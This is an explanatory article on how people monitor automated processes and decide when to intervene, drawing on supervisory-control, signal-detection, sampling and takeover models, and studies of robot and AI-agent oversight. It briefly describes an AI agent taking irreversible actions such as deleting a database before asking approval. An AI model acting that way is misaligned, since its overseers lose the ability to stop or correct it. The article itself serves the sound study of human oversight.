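# How people monitor automated processes and step in, and what automation does to the signals they give

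## What does it mean for a person to monitor an automated process?

A person monitors an automated process when a machine or program acts by itself while the person watches it and can stop or correct it. Pilots monitor autopilots this way, control-room operators monitor chemical plants, and programmers monitor AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps and carry them out with software tools. Engineers have studied this since the 1960s under the name supervisory control. Much of the difficulty lies with the person rather than the machine. The person has to decide how often to look and when to step in, and anyone who later reads the record has to work out what it means that the person did nothing most of the time.

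### One takeover, step by step

A test car in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the whole cycle. The goal was for the car to learn to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The test car was real, but the road and the obstacles were simulated, with an obstacle roughly every 30 metres. The car was driven by a learned policy, which is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. At each time step, the policy took in the car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane. It then output a steering angle and a speed.

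A human expert with a second steering wheel watched the same simulated road. While the driving looked safe, the expert did nothing. When the expert judged the car's position unsafe, for example because it was drifting towards the edge of the road, they turned the wheel, which gave them sole control. They steered back to safety, then pressed a button to let the policy drive again. The researchers recorded the expert's steering during these recoveries and trained the next version of the policy on it. A separate safety driver also watched the car at all times.

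Turning the wheel is an intervention, which is any act by which the monitor stops, corrects or takes over from a running process. An intervention is needed when there is a fault, meaning an action or state of the process that a fully informed monitor would want to stop or correct. The definition specifies a fully informed monitor because real monitors overlook faults, and if only the faults they noticed counted, no monitor could ever be said to miss one.

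### Where the idea came from

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term "supervisory control" to a comparison with office life that Ferrell and Sheridan drew in 1967. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed acts and report back in summary. In the strict sense of supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part by sensing, acting and sensing the result without a person's input each time. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing automatically.

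They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. They count small adjustments to the automatic controller's target values as monitoring if the controller keeps running, and use "intervening" to mean breaking into the loop. An operator who nudges a temperature setting is therefore still monitoring under their definition, but is intervening under the wider definition above. Anyone who compares intervention rates from two sources has to check which definition each one uses.

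Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the operator with two tasks. One is to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly. The other is to take over if it isn't, or to call someone more experienced. Taking over requires skills that fade while the machine does the work. Part of the irony is that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator, including checking a machine that the plant installed because it outperforms people.

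She also argues that part of the job is impossible. If a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at what she calls a "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. This seems right about decisions but less of a problem for outcomes. The expert in the test car could see that the car was heading for an obstacle without knowing how the policy computed a steering angle. The problem arises when a bad decision looks much like a good one until its effects appear.

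Psychologists describe a single mind in similar terms. They say a slow, deliberate process can block or interrupt a fast, automatic one, though this takes some effort. Kennedy and Bugajska's *Integrating Fast and Slow Cognitive Processes* models this interaction in a person trying not to blink.

### Approval, interruption and review

The policy in the test car did not need permission to steer. This distinguishes interruption from the other common ways of keeping a person involved, most clearly when the person does nothing. A process that needs approval before each action waits until the person gives it, while one that a person may interrupt carries on unless they step in. With review afterwards, the action has already happened, and the reviewer can only repair the damage or change the process for next time.

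*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes approval and review as common patterns, along with a hybrid. In the hybrid, the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, then stops and asks. A program watches for these signals, so the person who answers the requests never has to notice anything unprompted.

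Approving actions takes a person more time than monitoring but requires less foresight, because the person can inspect each proposed action. A monitor usually can't. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots on human takeovers, argue that a robot cannot realistically check every action with a person. The human in their set-up must therefore predict what the robot will do next and decide whether to take over before seeing it. If the prediction is wrong, the monitor may take over from a machine that was about to correct itself, or wait for a correction that never comes. Speed also matters, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot danger and react.

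*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once AI agents carry out long chains of them. It lists approval checkpoints, monitoring of a running agent and batch review as separate modes of oversight, for deployers to combine according to risk and reversibility.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to judge an agent's operations while it runs, because checking outputs misses errors and developers cannot list every possible failure in advance. The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. Reviewing the result at the end may be good enough for a draft document, but it comes too late for these actions. Approval also comes too late if the agent asks for it only after taking an irreversible action, which *From Language Models to World-Acting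 Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

People at work mix these modes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they configure the agent beforehand, plan with it, watch it in real time and review the result. Only watching in real time, with the option to pause or stop the run, matches the test car. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so the interviews show that these forms of monitoring exist but provide little evidence of how common each one is.

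People also use the word "intervention" broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient and to developers who watch aggregate data for weeks and then retrain the system. Retraining doesn't interrupt a running process, so it is closer to review.

### The general form

One line of probability covers the test car and most other cases of interruption:

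P(a | x) = g(x) · h(a | x) + (1 − g(x)) · m(a | x)

Here x is the situation at one moment, and a is a possible action in that situation. The term m(a | x) is the probability that the automated process takes action a if it has control, and h(a | x) is the same probability for the person. The gating rule g(x) gives the probability that the person is in control. On the left, P(a | x) is the probability that action a happens.

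Suppose the car is closing on an obstacle. The expert would certainly brake, the policy would brake with probability 0.6, and the expert takes over in 30 of every 100 moments like this one, so g is 0.3. The car then brakes with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Where the person has only a stop button, h puts all its weight on halting. (That option isn't always there. As Bainbridge notes, a crew has to stabilise an aircraft in the air because they cannot shut it down.)

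In the rule Kelly and colleagues wrote for their car, g is 1 whenever the expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states, and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic version allows for the fact that nobody else can predict these judgments with certainty, since the expert may be distracted or may read the road differently on different days. Korkmaz and Bıyık also use a yes-or-no variable to switch between the human's policy and the robot's, and its probability depends on the situation.

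The gate need not be a person. In DAgger, an earlier method for training a policy on an expert's corrections, g is set at random. When Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger for comparison, they used the expert's action with probability 0.85 at first and multiplied that probability by 0.85 after each round of training. This rule involves no monitoring, because the odds are the same whether the car is safe or about to crash. Kelly and colleagues also suspect that random switching makes people drive worse, since steering that takes effect only some of the time feels like a lag in the controls. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) replaces the random choice with a decision rule that picks the expert or the learner at every time step, letting the learner act only while a measure of its own uncertainty stays low. Roboticists call a method robot-gated when a program decides who acts, and human-gated when the person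 decides.

The formula describes switching between the expert's action and the policy's, not averaging them, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains for DAgger. If the expert would steer a car left around an obstacle and the policy would steer it right, switching follows one of them, while averaging sends the car straight into the obstacle. The formula does not cover systems that combine the two inputs. For example, *BlenDAgger* (2026) lets a person's corrections blend with the robot's actions instead of replacing them.

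The formula takes account of who had control a moment ago only if x includes that information. This matters in the test car, where g stays at 1 from the moment the expert takes the wheel until the button press. A recovery of forty time steps is therefore one intervention but forty human actions, so a drive with few interventions can still spend much of its time under human control. Kelly and colleagues assume that the expert sees the full situation while the policy gets only its sensor readings. This is reasonable for a driver looking at a road, but it fails in Bainbridge's control room, where the computer handles more variables than the operator can follow.

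### Hits, misses and false alarms

The gating rule treats the times when the monitor was right to step in the same as the times when they weren't. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell a signal from noise, separates them. The invented counts below describe a monitor who watches 1,000 actions, of which 50 are faults.

| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor does nothing | Total |
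|---|---|---|---|
| Action is a fault | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Action is sound | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (correct rejections) | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of faults on which the monitor intervenes, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions on which the monitor intervenes, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. About a third of this monitor's interventions (19 of 59) were still unnecessary, because sound actions outnumber faults nineteen to one.

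Behind the two rates the theory puts two separate properties of the monitor. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion, written c, as the threshold of evidence that a person requires. In the standard model every action gives the monitor some impression of wrongness. Faults give a stronger impression on average, the impressions scatter in two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor acts whenever an impression passes the threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With z as the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

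d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.9

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) = −½ × (0.84 − 2.05) ≈ 0.6

Suppose a second monitor watches the same 1,000 actions and scores 46 hits and 70 false alarms. The sensitivity is still about 2.9, but the criterion has dropped to about 0. This monitor tells faults from sound actions about as well as the first, but acts on less evidence, stepping in 116 times instead of 59. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that the process was producing twice as many faults.

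A hit in the table also doesn't show whether the intervention worked. A driver may detect a fault but grab the wheel half a second too late to avoid an obstacle. According to Gaube and colleagues, the effectiveness of error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions do any good.

### What the monitor can see, and what an outsider can see

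The visibility of a fault is the probability that an attentive monitor would notice it in time to act. It depends on the fault and the display as much as on the person. Bainbridge describes the classic way that visibility falls, which is that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further every hour. The level gauge shows no change until the valve is fully open, and by then there isn't much time left to act. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Visibility sets a rough upper limit on the hit rate, since even a monitor who never looks away will miss most of the faults that the display hides.

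An outsider cannot tell from the record of interventions whether an operator was monitoring during a quiet shift, because an operator who watches closely and one who reads a newspaper both leave an empty record. Plants have tried to address this by making operators keep a written log of instrument readings. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so the log can be complete while nobody is monitoring. Approval buttons on AI agents have the same weakness, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions and how well the system recovers, rather than only check that the button exists.

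An outsider who has only the log of interventions sees only the bottom row of the table, 59 and 941. Splitting those totals into hits, misses and the rest requires independent knowledge of which actions were faults. The test car's data could not provide this, because Kelly and colleagues defined the safe states as those the expert judged safe. Any danger the expert failed to notice therefore counted as safe driving.

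## How often should a monitor look?

The expert in the test car had nothing to do except watch. Most monitors have other instruments to read or other work to finish, so they look at a process from time to time and accept that something may go wrong between looks. How often they should look depends on why they are looking. Someone who wants to know where a pointer is at every moment has to look at a rate set by how fast the pointer moves. If the aim is only to limit the damage from faults, they can look less often as faults become rarer, at least under some assumptions.

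### Following a moving pointer

In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders borrowed a rule from communications engineering, the sampling theorem. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency at which it varies, measured in cycles per second (Hz). To reconstruct the signal from separate readings, an observer needs at least 2W readings a second. Someone who reads a steady wave only once per cycle gets the same value every time and would mistake the wave for a flat line. An observer must look at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.08 Hz about every six seconds, and at one with 0.64 Hz more than once a second.

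Senders tested this on five students who watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that fitted his results:

looks per second at a dial = 0.05 + 2.44W

The slope was close to the predicted 2, and the correlation was 0.98. But when Senders gave five other students six dials, including two very slow ones, the slope dropped to 0.61. The relationship was still almost perfectly linear but no longer matched the theorem. The fitted line for six dials implies that people looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about three times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) about half as often as needed.

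One possible reason is that people forget where a slow pointer was and look again. Another is that they can see a pointer's speed as well as its position, which cuts the required rate from 2W to W. Eisma and colleagues point out that the second explanation can't account for the difference between the four-dial and six-dial results, since people could see the pointers' speed in both.

Senders' equipment could not record the eyes and the pointers together, so he could not check whether people looked at a dial because of what its pointer was doing at that moment. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Their slopes ran from 0.61 in the first 90-second video to 0.68 in the seventh, very close to Senders' figure. People did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near its threshold as at one 45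 degrees away, and they also looked more often at fast-moving pointers. The slope also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 when they were at the outer edges.

Bandwidth predicts how people divide their looks on average, but not when they will look next. Looking as often as the theorem requires doesn't guarantee good detection either. The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They did worst on the slowest dial, at 31%, even though they looked at it more often than the theorem required.

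In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) adds that people match the theorem only under certain conditions. Beginners may go round the dials clockwise, and their looks settle into the predicted pattern only after hours of practice. By then they are hardly aware of where they are looking. A colleague of Moray's who ran a similar task did not get Senders' result at all, and suggested that people follow the theorem only when they are working near their limit. When they have effort to spare, they make up conscious strategies, which tend to be worse.

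The time each look takes also matters, because an operator reading one display cannot see anything else. Moray describes radar operators who seldom looked at one information board but tended to stay on it once they did, probably because it held a lot of text and was hard to read. An operator looking at the board had a 0.69 chance of still looking at it a second later, against 0.40 for the fighter aircraft on the screen.

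For a monitor of an automated process, the larger limitation is that the theorem has no term for faults. If a temperature gauge wobbles at the same speed whether its controller fails every day or once in ten years, Senders' rule calls for looking at it equally often in both cases. The rule also gives the same looking rate for a gauge on a reactor and a gauge on a coffee machine if their pointers have the same bandwidth.

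### Putting a price on each look

In Thomas Sheridan's 1970 model, as Moray describes it, the best interval between observations balances the effort of looking against the risk of acting on stale information. Operators don't need to look constantly because they can extrapolate from their last observation.

Suppose a value drifts at random, so that the expected squared error of the operator's last reading grows by σ² every minute. If the operator looks every T minutes, this error rises from zero after each look to σ²T just before the next, and averages σ²T/2. If each look carries a penalty of c, and each unit of squared error carries a penalty of k per minute, the total penalty per minute is c/T + kσ²T/2. The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises, and the total is lowest when they are equal.

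Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people find that balance. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, such as avoiding long intervals between samples even when those were best. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what sort of signal would have made each person's choices most nearly optimal, and measured the person's error by how much that signal differed from the real one.

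These participants looked too often, whereas the usual worry with automation is that people look too seldom. But the participants were predicting a signal that always moved, so they learned something new from every look. People monitoring for faults mostly learn that nothing has happened, so we can't safely assume that they also look too often.

Drivers also adjust how long they look away from the road. Jokinen (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, cites a model in which these glances last between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on what the traffic demands. Jokinen argues that drivers weigh the probable consequences of each switch between tasks rather than following a fixed rule.

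### How the best interval changes as faults become rarer

The same reasoning works for faults. Suppose faults start at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each one continues until the monitor looks. Each look carries a penalty of c, and each minute that a fault goes undetected carries a penalty of k.

A monitor who looks every T minutes makes 1/T looks a minute, at a cost of c/T. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts T/2 minutes before the monitor sees it and costs kT/2. With λ faults a minute, the total cost per minute is:

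C(T) = c/T + kλT/2

At the minimum, the slope of this curve is zero:

−c/T² + kλ/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(kλ))

The best interval therefore grows with the square root of the time between faults. With c = 1 and k = 10, the table compares a process that has one fault every 20 minutes with an improved version that has one every 2,000 minutes.

| | λ = 0.05 a minute | λ = 0.0005 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
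| Looks per hour | 30 | 3 |
| Faults in 100 hours | 300 | 3 |
| Average time before the monitor sees a fault | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Total undetected fault time in 100 hours | 300 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Looks per fault | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost per minute | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Faults become a hundred times rarer, but each one lasts ten times longer before the monitor sees it, so the total time spent in an undetected fault falls only tenfold. The monitor has cut their looks by exactly the amount that minimises the combined loss from looking and from undetected faults, so the cut isn't a sign of laziness. A monitor who kept looking every two minutes would incur about five times the minimum loss, almost all of it from looks that found nothing.

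Looking twice as often as is best, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. The monitor also has to guess λ, but because the formula uses its square root, a wrong guess causes a proportionally smaller error in the time between looks. Someone who believes faults are a quarter as common as they are will wait twice as long between looks as they should, which also raises the total cost by 25%. Faults will last twice as long, though, which may matter more to the people they harm than to whoever set the value of c.

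The derivation assumes that one look always reveals a fault. If each look reveals it only half the time, and the chances are independent, a fault lasts 1.5T on average instead of 0.5T. The best interval for the improved process then drops from 20 minutes to about 11.5. So if a process makes fewer faults but the remaining ones are harder to see, the monitor should reduce how often they look by less than the fault rate alone suggests. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a display that obscures a fault on one look will often obscure it on the next.

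The model above also assumes that a fault stays correctable until the monitor looks. Suppose instead that a fault can be corrected only in its first four minutes, that a missed fault costs 40 in total, and that a look still costs 1. Looking every four minutes catches every fault, so there is no reason to look more often. Looking every eight minutes catches half. Each look catches the faults from the past four minutes, an average of 4λ, so it saves an average of 160λ. The monitor should look every four minutes as long as that exceeds 1. If faults are rarer than one in 160 minutes, looks cost more than they save, and the best policy is not to look at all. As the process improves, the best interval therefore stays at four minutes rather than lengthening gradually, until monitoring is no longer worthwhile. At that point an alarm would be a better use of money than a person.

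### A model in which reliability makes no difference

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the square-root rule. They modelled a flight simulation in which a person has three equally important tasks: steering with a joystick, keeping fuel levels within limits, and watching four engine gauges. An automatic system corrects most abnormal gauge readings. When it fails, the person has ten seconds to correct the reading by hand before the reading resets and counts as a miss.

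Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. Automation that corrected 87.5% of them left the person two failures to catch, and automation that corrected 56.25% left seven.

The model assumes that the person makes at most one look a second and has to divide those looks among the tasks. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display, the best strategy minimises

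C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1

The penalty for each display runs from 1, when the person never looks at it, to 0, when they look at nothing else. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures the person misses. Bagheri and Jamieson estimated the penalty curves by having a few people look at one display at a time, paced by a metronome, and measuring how badly they did at different rates of looking.

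The best strategy was almost the same for both levels of reliability. The person should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson explain that failures come without warning, so catching a given share of them requires the same rate of looking regardless of how many there are.

That is true, but it settles the question only because the model's penalty depends on the share of failures missed, not the number. Missing both failures in a reliable block carries the same penalty as missing all seven in an unreliable one, so each failure counts for 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second. In the inspection formula, this is equivalent to raising k by the same factor by which λ falls, so kλ stays constant and T does too.

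The inspection model assumes that each fault does the same harm however rare faults are, so a monitor gains less from looking at a process with fewer faults. This assumption suits jobs where the number of faults matters, such as when each undetected fault spoils one batch of product. The share of faults caught matters to an employer who promises to catch 95% of them, or to a designer who wants to compare monitors across different machines.

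The models also treat the cost of a look differently. In the inspection model it is a fixed amount, c. Bagheri and Jamieson count it only as time taken from the other two tasks, and they acknowledge that this captures the cost of "looking for nothing" only indirectly. This difference alone would not make the best interval independent of reliability. If their model had also assigned a fixed cost to each missed failure, a more reliable system would have given the person less reason to take time from steering. The ten-second limit does push towards a constant interval, for the same reason as the four-minute limit above, as long as looking is worthwhile at all.

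Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum is a benchmark, not a realistic target, because people also have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. Their model assumes that people look at regular intervals. They doubt this holds for the fuel task, where they would expect people to check more often as a tank nears its limit. They also found that a person looking at the best rate would catch almost all the malfunctions without any automatic correction, so they question whether the task needed automating.

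### When a missed fault shows complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault is not enough to show that a monitor was complacent, although accident investigators often draw that conclusion. As Bagheri and Jamieson summarise the argument, even a monitor who looks at the optimal rate will miss some signals. To show complacency, an investigator has to specify the optimal rate and then show that the monitor looked less often. Moray later called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutectic" and monitoring more often than that "sceptical".

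In the inspection model, with one fault every 2,000 minutes, the best monitor looks every 20 minutes. If a fault starts one minute after a look, it runs for 19 minutes before anyone sees it. An investigator who finds 19 minutes of ignored warnings may well conclude that the operator was not paying attention, even though the burden of looking more often would, on average, have outweighed the benefit of seeing faults sooner. A monitor who looks only every 40 minutes may happen to look just after a fault starts and be praised for a quick response.

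If the damage from those 19 minutes is unacceptable, the remedy is to make checking easier, make faults more obvious, or add an alarm. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki: "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Even by this argument, a monitor who misses a fault can still be complacent, though the benchmark is open to dispute. Bagheri and Jamieson applied their benchmark to eye-tracking data from their earlier experiment, in which 24 people worked through twelve ten-minute blocks. People with consistently reliable automation caught a smaller share of the failures than the other groups and looked at the gauges less often. Their looking was also significantly worse than the optimum, which is evidence of complacency by Moray and Inagaki's definition.

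Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless argue that the group was not complacent. They reason that complacency should have grown with time on a reliable system, whereas the group's monitoring improved after the third block and was comparable to that of the other groups by the eighth. This is a reasonable point about how the behaviour developed, but it doesn't explain the early blocks, when the group's monitoring was furthest from the optimum.

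The choice between share and number may explain them better. Participants were told that the three tasks were equally important, but not how much a single missed failure mattered. A participant who gave every failure the same weight had less reason to watch a system that failed twice in ten minutes than one that failed seven times. By the inspection formula, their best interval between looks would be about 1.9 times as long (the square root of 7/2) for the system that failed less often, although the formula fits this task only loosely because the failures vanish after ten seconds. Whether the same eye movements count as complacent or sensible could therefore depend on how missed failures are weighted.

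Whichever benchmark investigators choose, they need a record of when the monitor looked. In the improved process above, a fault occurs about once every 33 hours, and a monitor who catches one after five minutes could be looking every 20 minutes or every 40. With a log of the looks, an investigator could tell which within a couple of hours.

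## What makes a person step in?

A log of when a person checked the process would show when they could have noticed a fault, but not why they stepped in after one check and not another. Whether they step in depends on the gating rule, g(x), and researchers disagree about what x has to include. Some models are based on the person's attitudes and predict a takeover when people trust themselves more than the machine. Others are based on the process and predict a takeover after an unusually large error, a bad action, or a period without progress.

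### Trust and self-confidence

Much of the evidence about attitudes comes from simulated pasteurisation plants. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran such a plant and rated their trust in its automatic controllers and their confidence in running it by hand. A fault affected trust over several trials, not only the one in which it happened. Trust, self-confidence and individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The same model worked in another experiment with different faults. People also checked the automation more often when they distrusted it, so trust affects how often they look as well as whether they step in.

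Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this into a model that runs step by step. In simplified form, T is trust, S is self-confidence, A is how capable the machine seems, and M is how capable the person seems to themselves:

T(n) = (1 − r) · T(n − 1) + r · A(n) + noise

S(n) = (1 − r) · S(n − 1) + r · M(n) + noise

preference for automation = T(n) − S(n)

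The parameter r sets how quickly attitudes follow recent experience. A person using automation takes over when their preference for it falls below −θ, and hands control back when that preference rises above θ.

Suppose r is 0.5, θ is 0.27, self-confidence stays at 0.7 and trust starts at 1. A fault then cuts the machine's apparent capability from 1 to 0.2. Ignoring the noise, trust falls to 0.6 and then 0.4, so the preference goes from 0.3 to −0.1 to −0.3. The person takes over at the second step, when the preference drops below −θ. If an engineer repairs the machine immediately, trust climbs to 0.7, 0.85, 0.925, 0.963 and 0.981. The preference doesn't exceed θ until the fifth step, so the person keeps control for several steps after the repair.

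Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials. Each trial began under automatic control, and participants could switch at any time. The researchers introduced faults that impaired either the automatic or the manual control and grew larger over ten trials. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. Participants mostly stayed in one mode for a whole trial, a pattern the model reproduces through its threshold. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance across the four conditions.

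Those percentages show that the model can describe the data, but they are weaker evidence that it would predict new data, because Gao and Lee chose some parameter values by searching for a good fit. For one condition, they also changed one parameter at a time. Setting θ to 0 cut the fit from 79% to 6%, while setting r to 1, which removes the memory from trust and self-confidence, cut it only to 77%. The fit to these data therefore depends heavily on the threshold and little on the slow change in attitudes.

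The model also uses the same threshold for switching in either direction, but people don't always behave that way. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automation, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances disrupted manual control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. But Gao and Lee's participants favoured automation from the start, and the model needed a positive initial bias to match them. A bias can account for either group, but predicting a new operator's behaviour would require knowing the bias's direction beforehand.

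An earlier experiment suggested that people's trust in a machine develops first from faith in it, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

For someone watching a robot or an AI agent, the main limitation of the pasteuriser models is their timescale. They predict how much of a four-minute trial a person spends in automatic control, but not when in the trial the person will take over. They can explain why one monitor takes over more than another from the same machine, including when the machine is working properly.

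### An error larger than usual

A model from engineering research on manual control has a more definite trigger. In 1969 Phatak and Bekey proposed that people notice a change in the system they are steering when the error, or its rate of change, leaves a fixed region. They set the limits at twice the fastest rate of change seen before the system changed.

In *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error*, van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022) tested those limits on six students in a flight simulator at Delft University of Technology. The students used a side stick to keep a pitch error as close to zero as they could. The simulated aircraft changed partway through each run. At first the stick's position roughly set how fast the nose moved, and afterwards it roughly set how fast that movement sped up or slowed down, which is much harder to control. The students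 pressed a button when they noticed the change.

Over 96 runs, people signalled that they had detected the change a median of 6.6 seconds after it happened. In three runs they signalled before anything had changed, and in one they missed the change. Phatak and Bekey's limits predict that people would have missed the change in 92.7% of the runs, so they were reacting to much smaller errors than the old model assumed.

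Van Ham and colleagues then tried limits based on how much each signal varied before the change, measured in standard deviations (σ). A limit of 3.9σ worked best. The table compares its predictions with what the students did. "Expected" means 2.2 to 7.4 seconds after the change, the range in an earlier experiment.

| | Too early | Expected | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 6.25% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 1.05% |
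| Limit of 3.9σ | 9.38% | 46.9% | 32.3% | 11.5% |

The totals are fairly close, though the rule misses about ten times as many changes as the students did. The totals could also agree even if the rule and the students disagreed about individual runs. The researchers also chose the value 3.9 using these same runs.

A limit in standard deviations suggests that people judge an error against the variation they are used to. If so, a monitor used to a smoother machine should react to smaller errors. This experiment can't test that, because the ordinary variation was nearly the same for all six students. A fixed limit of about 0.09 radians (3.9 × 0.023), or five degrees, would fit the position error as well as one that scales with the variation. To tell which kind of limit people use, researchers would have to give them machines with different amounts of ordinary variation.

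The students were also steering the whole time, and they only had to report a change. A person watching an autopilot has no stick to feel and has to decide whether taking over is worthwhile. The Delft result is therefore evidence about detection, which comes before the decision to step in. It also shows that the same fault can be easier to notice at some times than at others. The students consistently reported the change sooner with some target movements than with others, although the aircraft changed in the same way each time.

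### An action worse than the monitor's own

A robot arm reaching for a can has no natural scale of error like the one for pitch, so roboticists use the idea of value from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The value of a situation x, written V(x), is the expected reward from following a policy from there onwards. Q(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a first and then following the policy. A good action has a high Q compared with the alternatives.

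Researchers who develop methods for learning from interventions often test them on simulated people, because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. Each simulated person needs a gating rule, which determines when they step in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated users in RLIF, a learning method by Luo and colleagues, decide whether to step in based on how much worse the robot's current action is than the one a reference policy would choose. This rule ignores what happened earlier, so two robots in the same position and about to make the same movement are equally likely to draw an intervention, even if one has been stuck there for a minute.

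Korkmaz and Bıyık use a probit rule in *MILE*, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

P(step in) = Φ(Q(x, a_h) − expected Q(x, a_r) − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take, a_r is the action they predict the robot will take, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the mean.

Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose the person expects the robot to miss the jar with probability 0.8 and knock it off with probability 0.2. Missing the jar is worth 5, breaking a glass jar is worth −5, and c is 1. The robot's expected value is 3, the person's own action is worth 5, and the chance of a takeover is Φ(5 − 3 − 1) = 84%. If the robot behaves the same way but the jar is plastic and knocking it off is worth 4, the robot's expected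 value is 4.8 and the chance of a takeover drops to Φ(5 − 4.8 − 1) = 21%.

Q can't be observed directly, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with Q. The difference between two Q values then equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so they can estimate the rule from recorded behaviour. They set c and the spread of the bell curve separately for each task. On their real robot, c was 70 and the spread was 100, which gives a 24% chance of intervention at each time step even when the person expects no difference in value. A good part of the predicted intervention rate therefore does not depend on the robot's mistakes.

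They tested the rule on ten people, aged 20 to 28, who watched a robot arm try to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. Participants first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do. They could then take over at any time with a games controller, and the intervention rate was around 30–40%. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention, which is right about 60–70% of the time at that rate.

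This is evidence that the model captures something about when people step in. It doesn't establish that people compare the robot's next action with their own, because neither alternative represented a different theory. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their rule leaves out how people judge a situation over time, such as by waiting for a recoverable failure before taking over. They also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

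### A period without progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked whether the quality of a single action predicts takeovers at all. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks as it learned. They watched it from two camera angles and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 task attempts and 200,000 time steps, with about 40,000 of those steps under human control.

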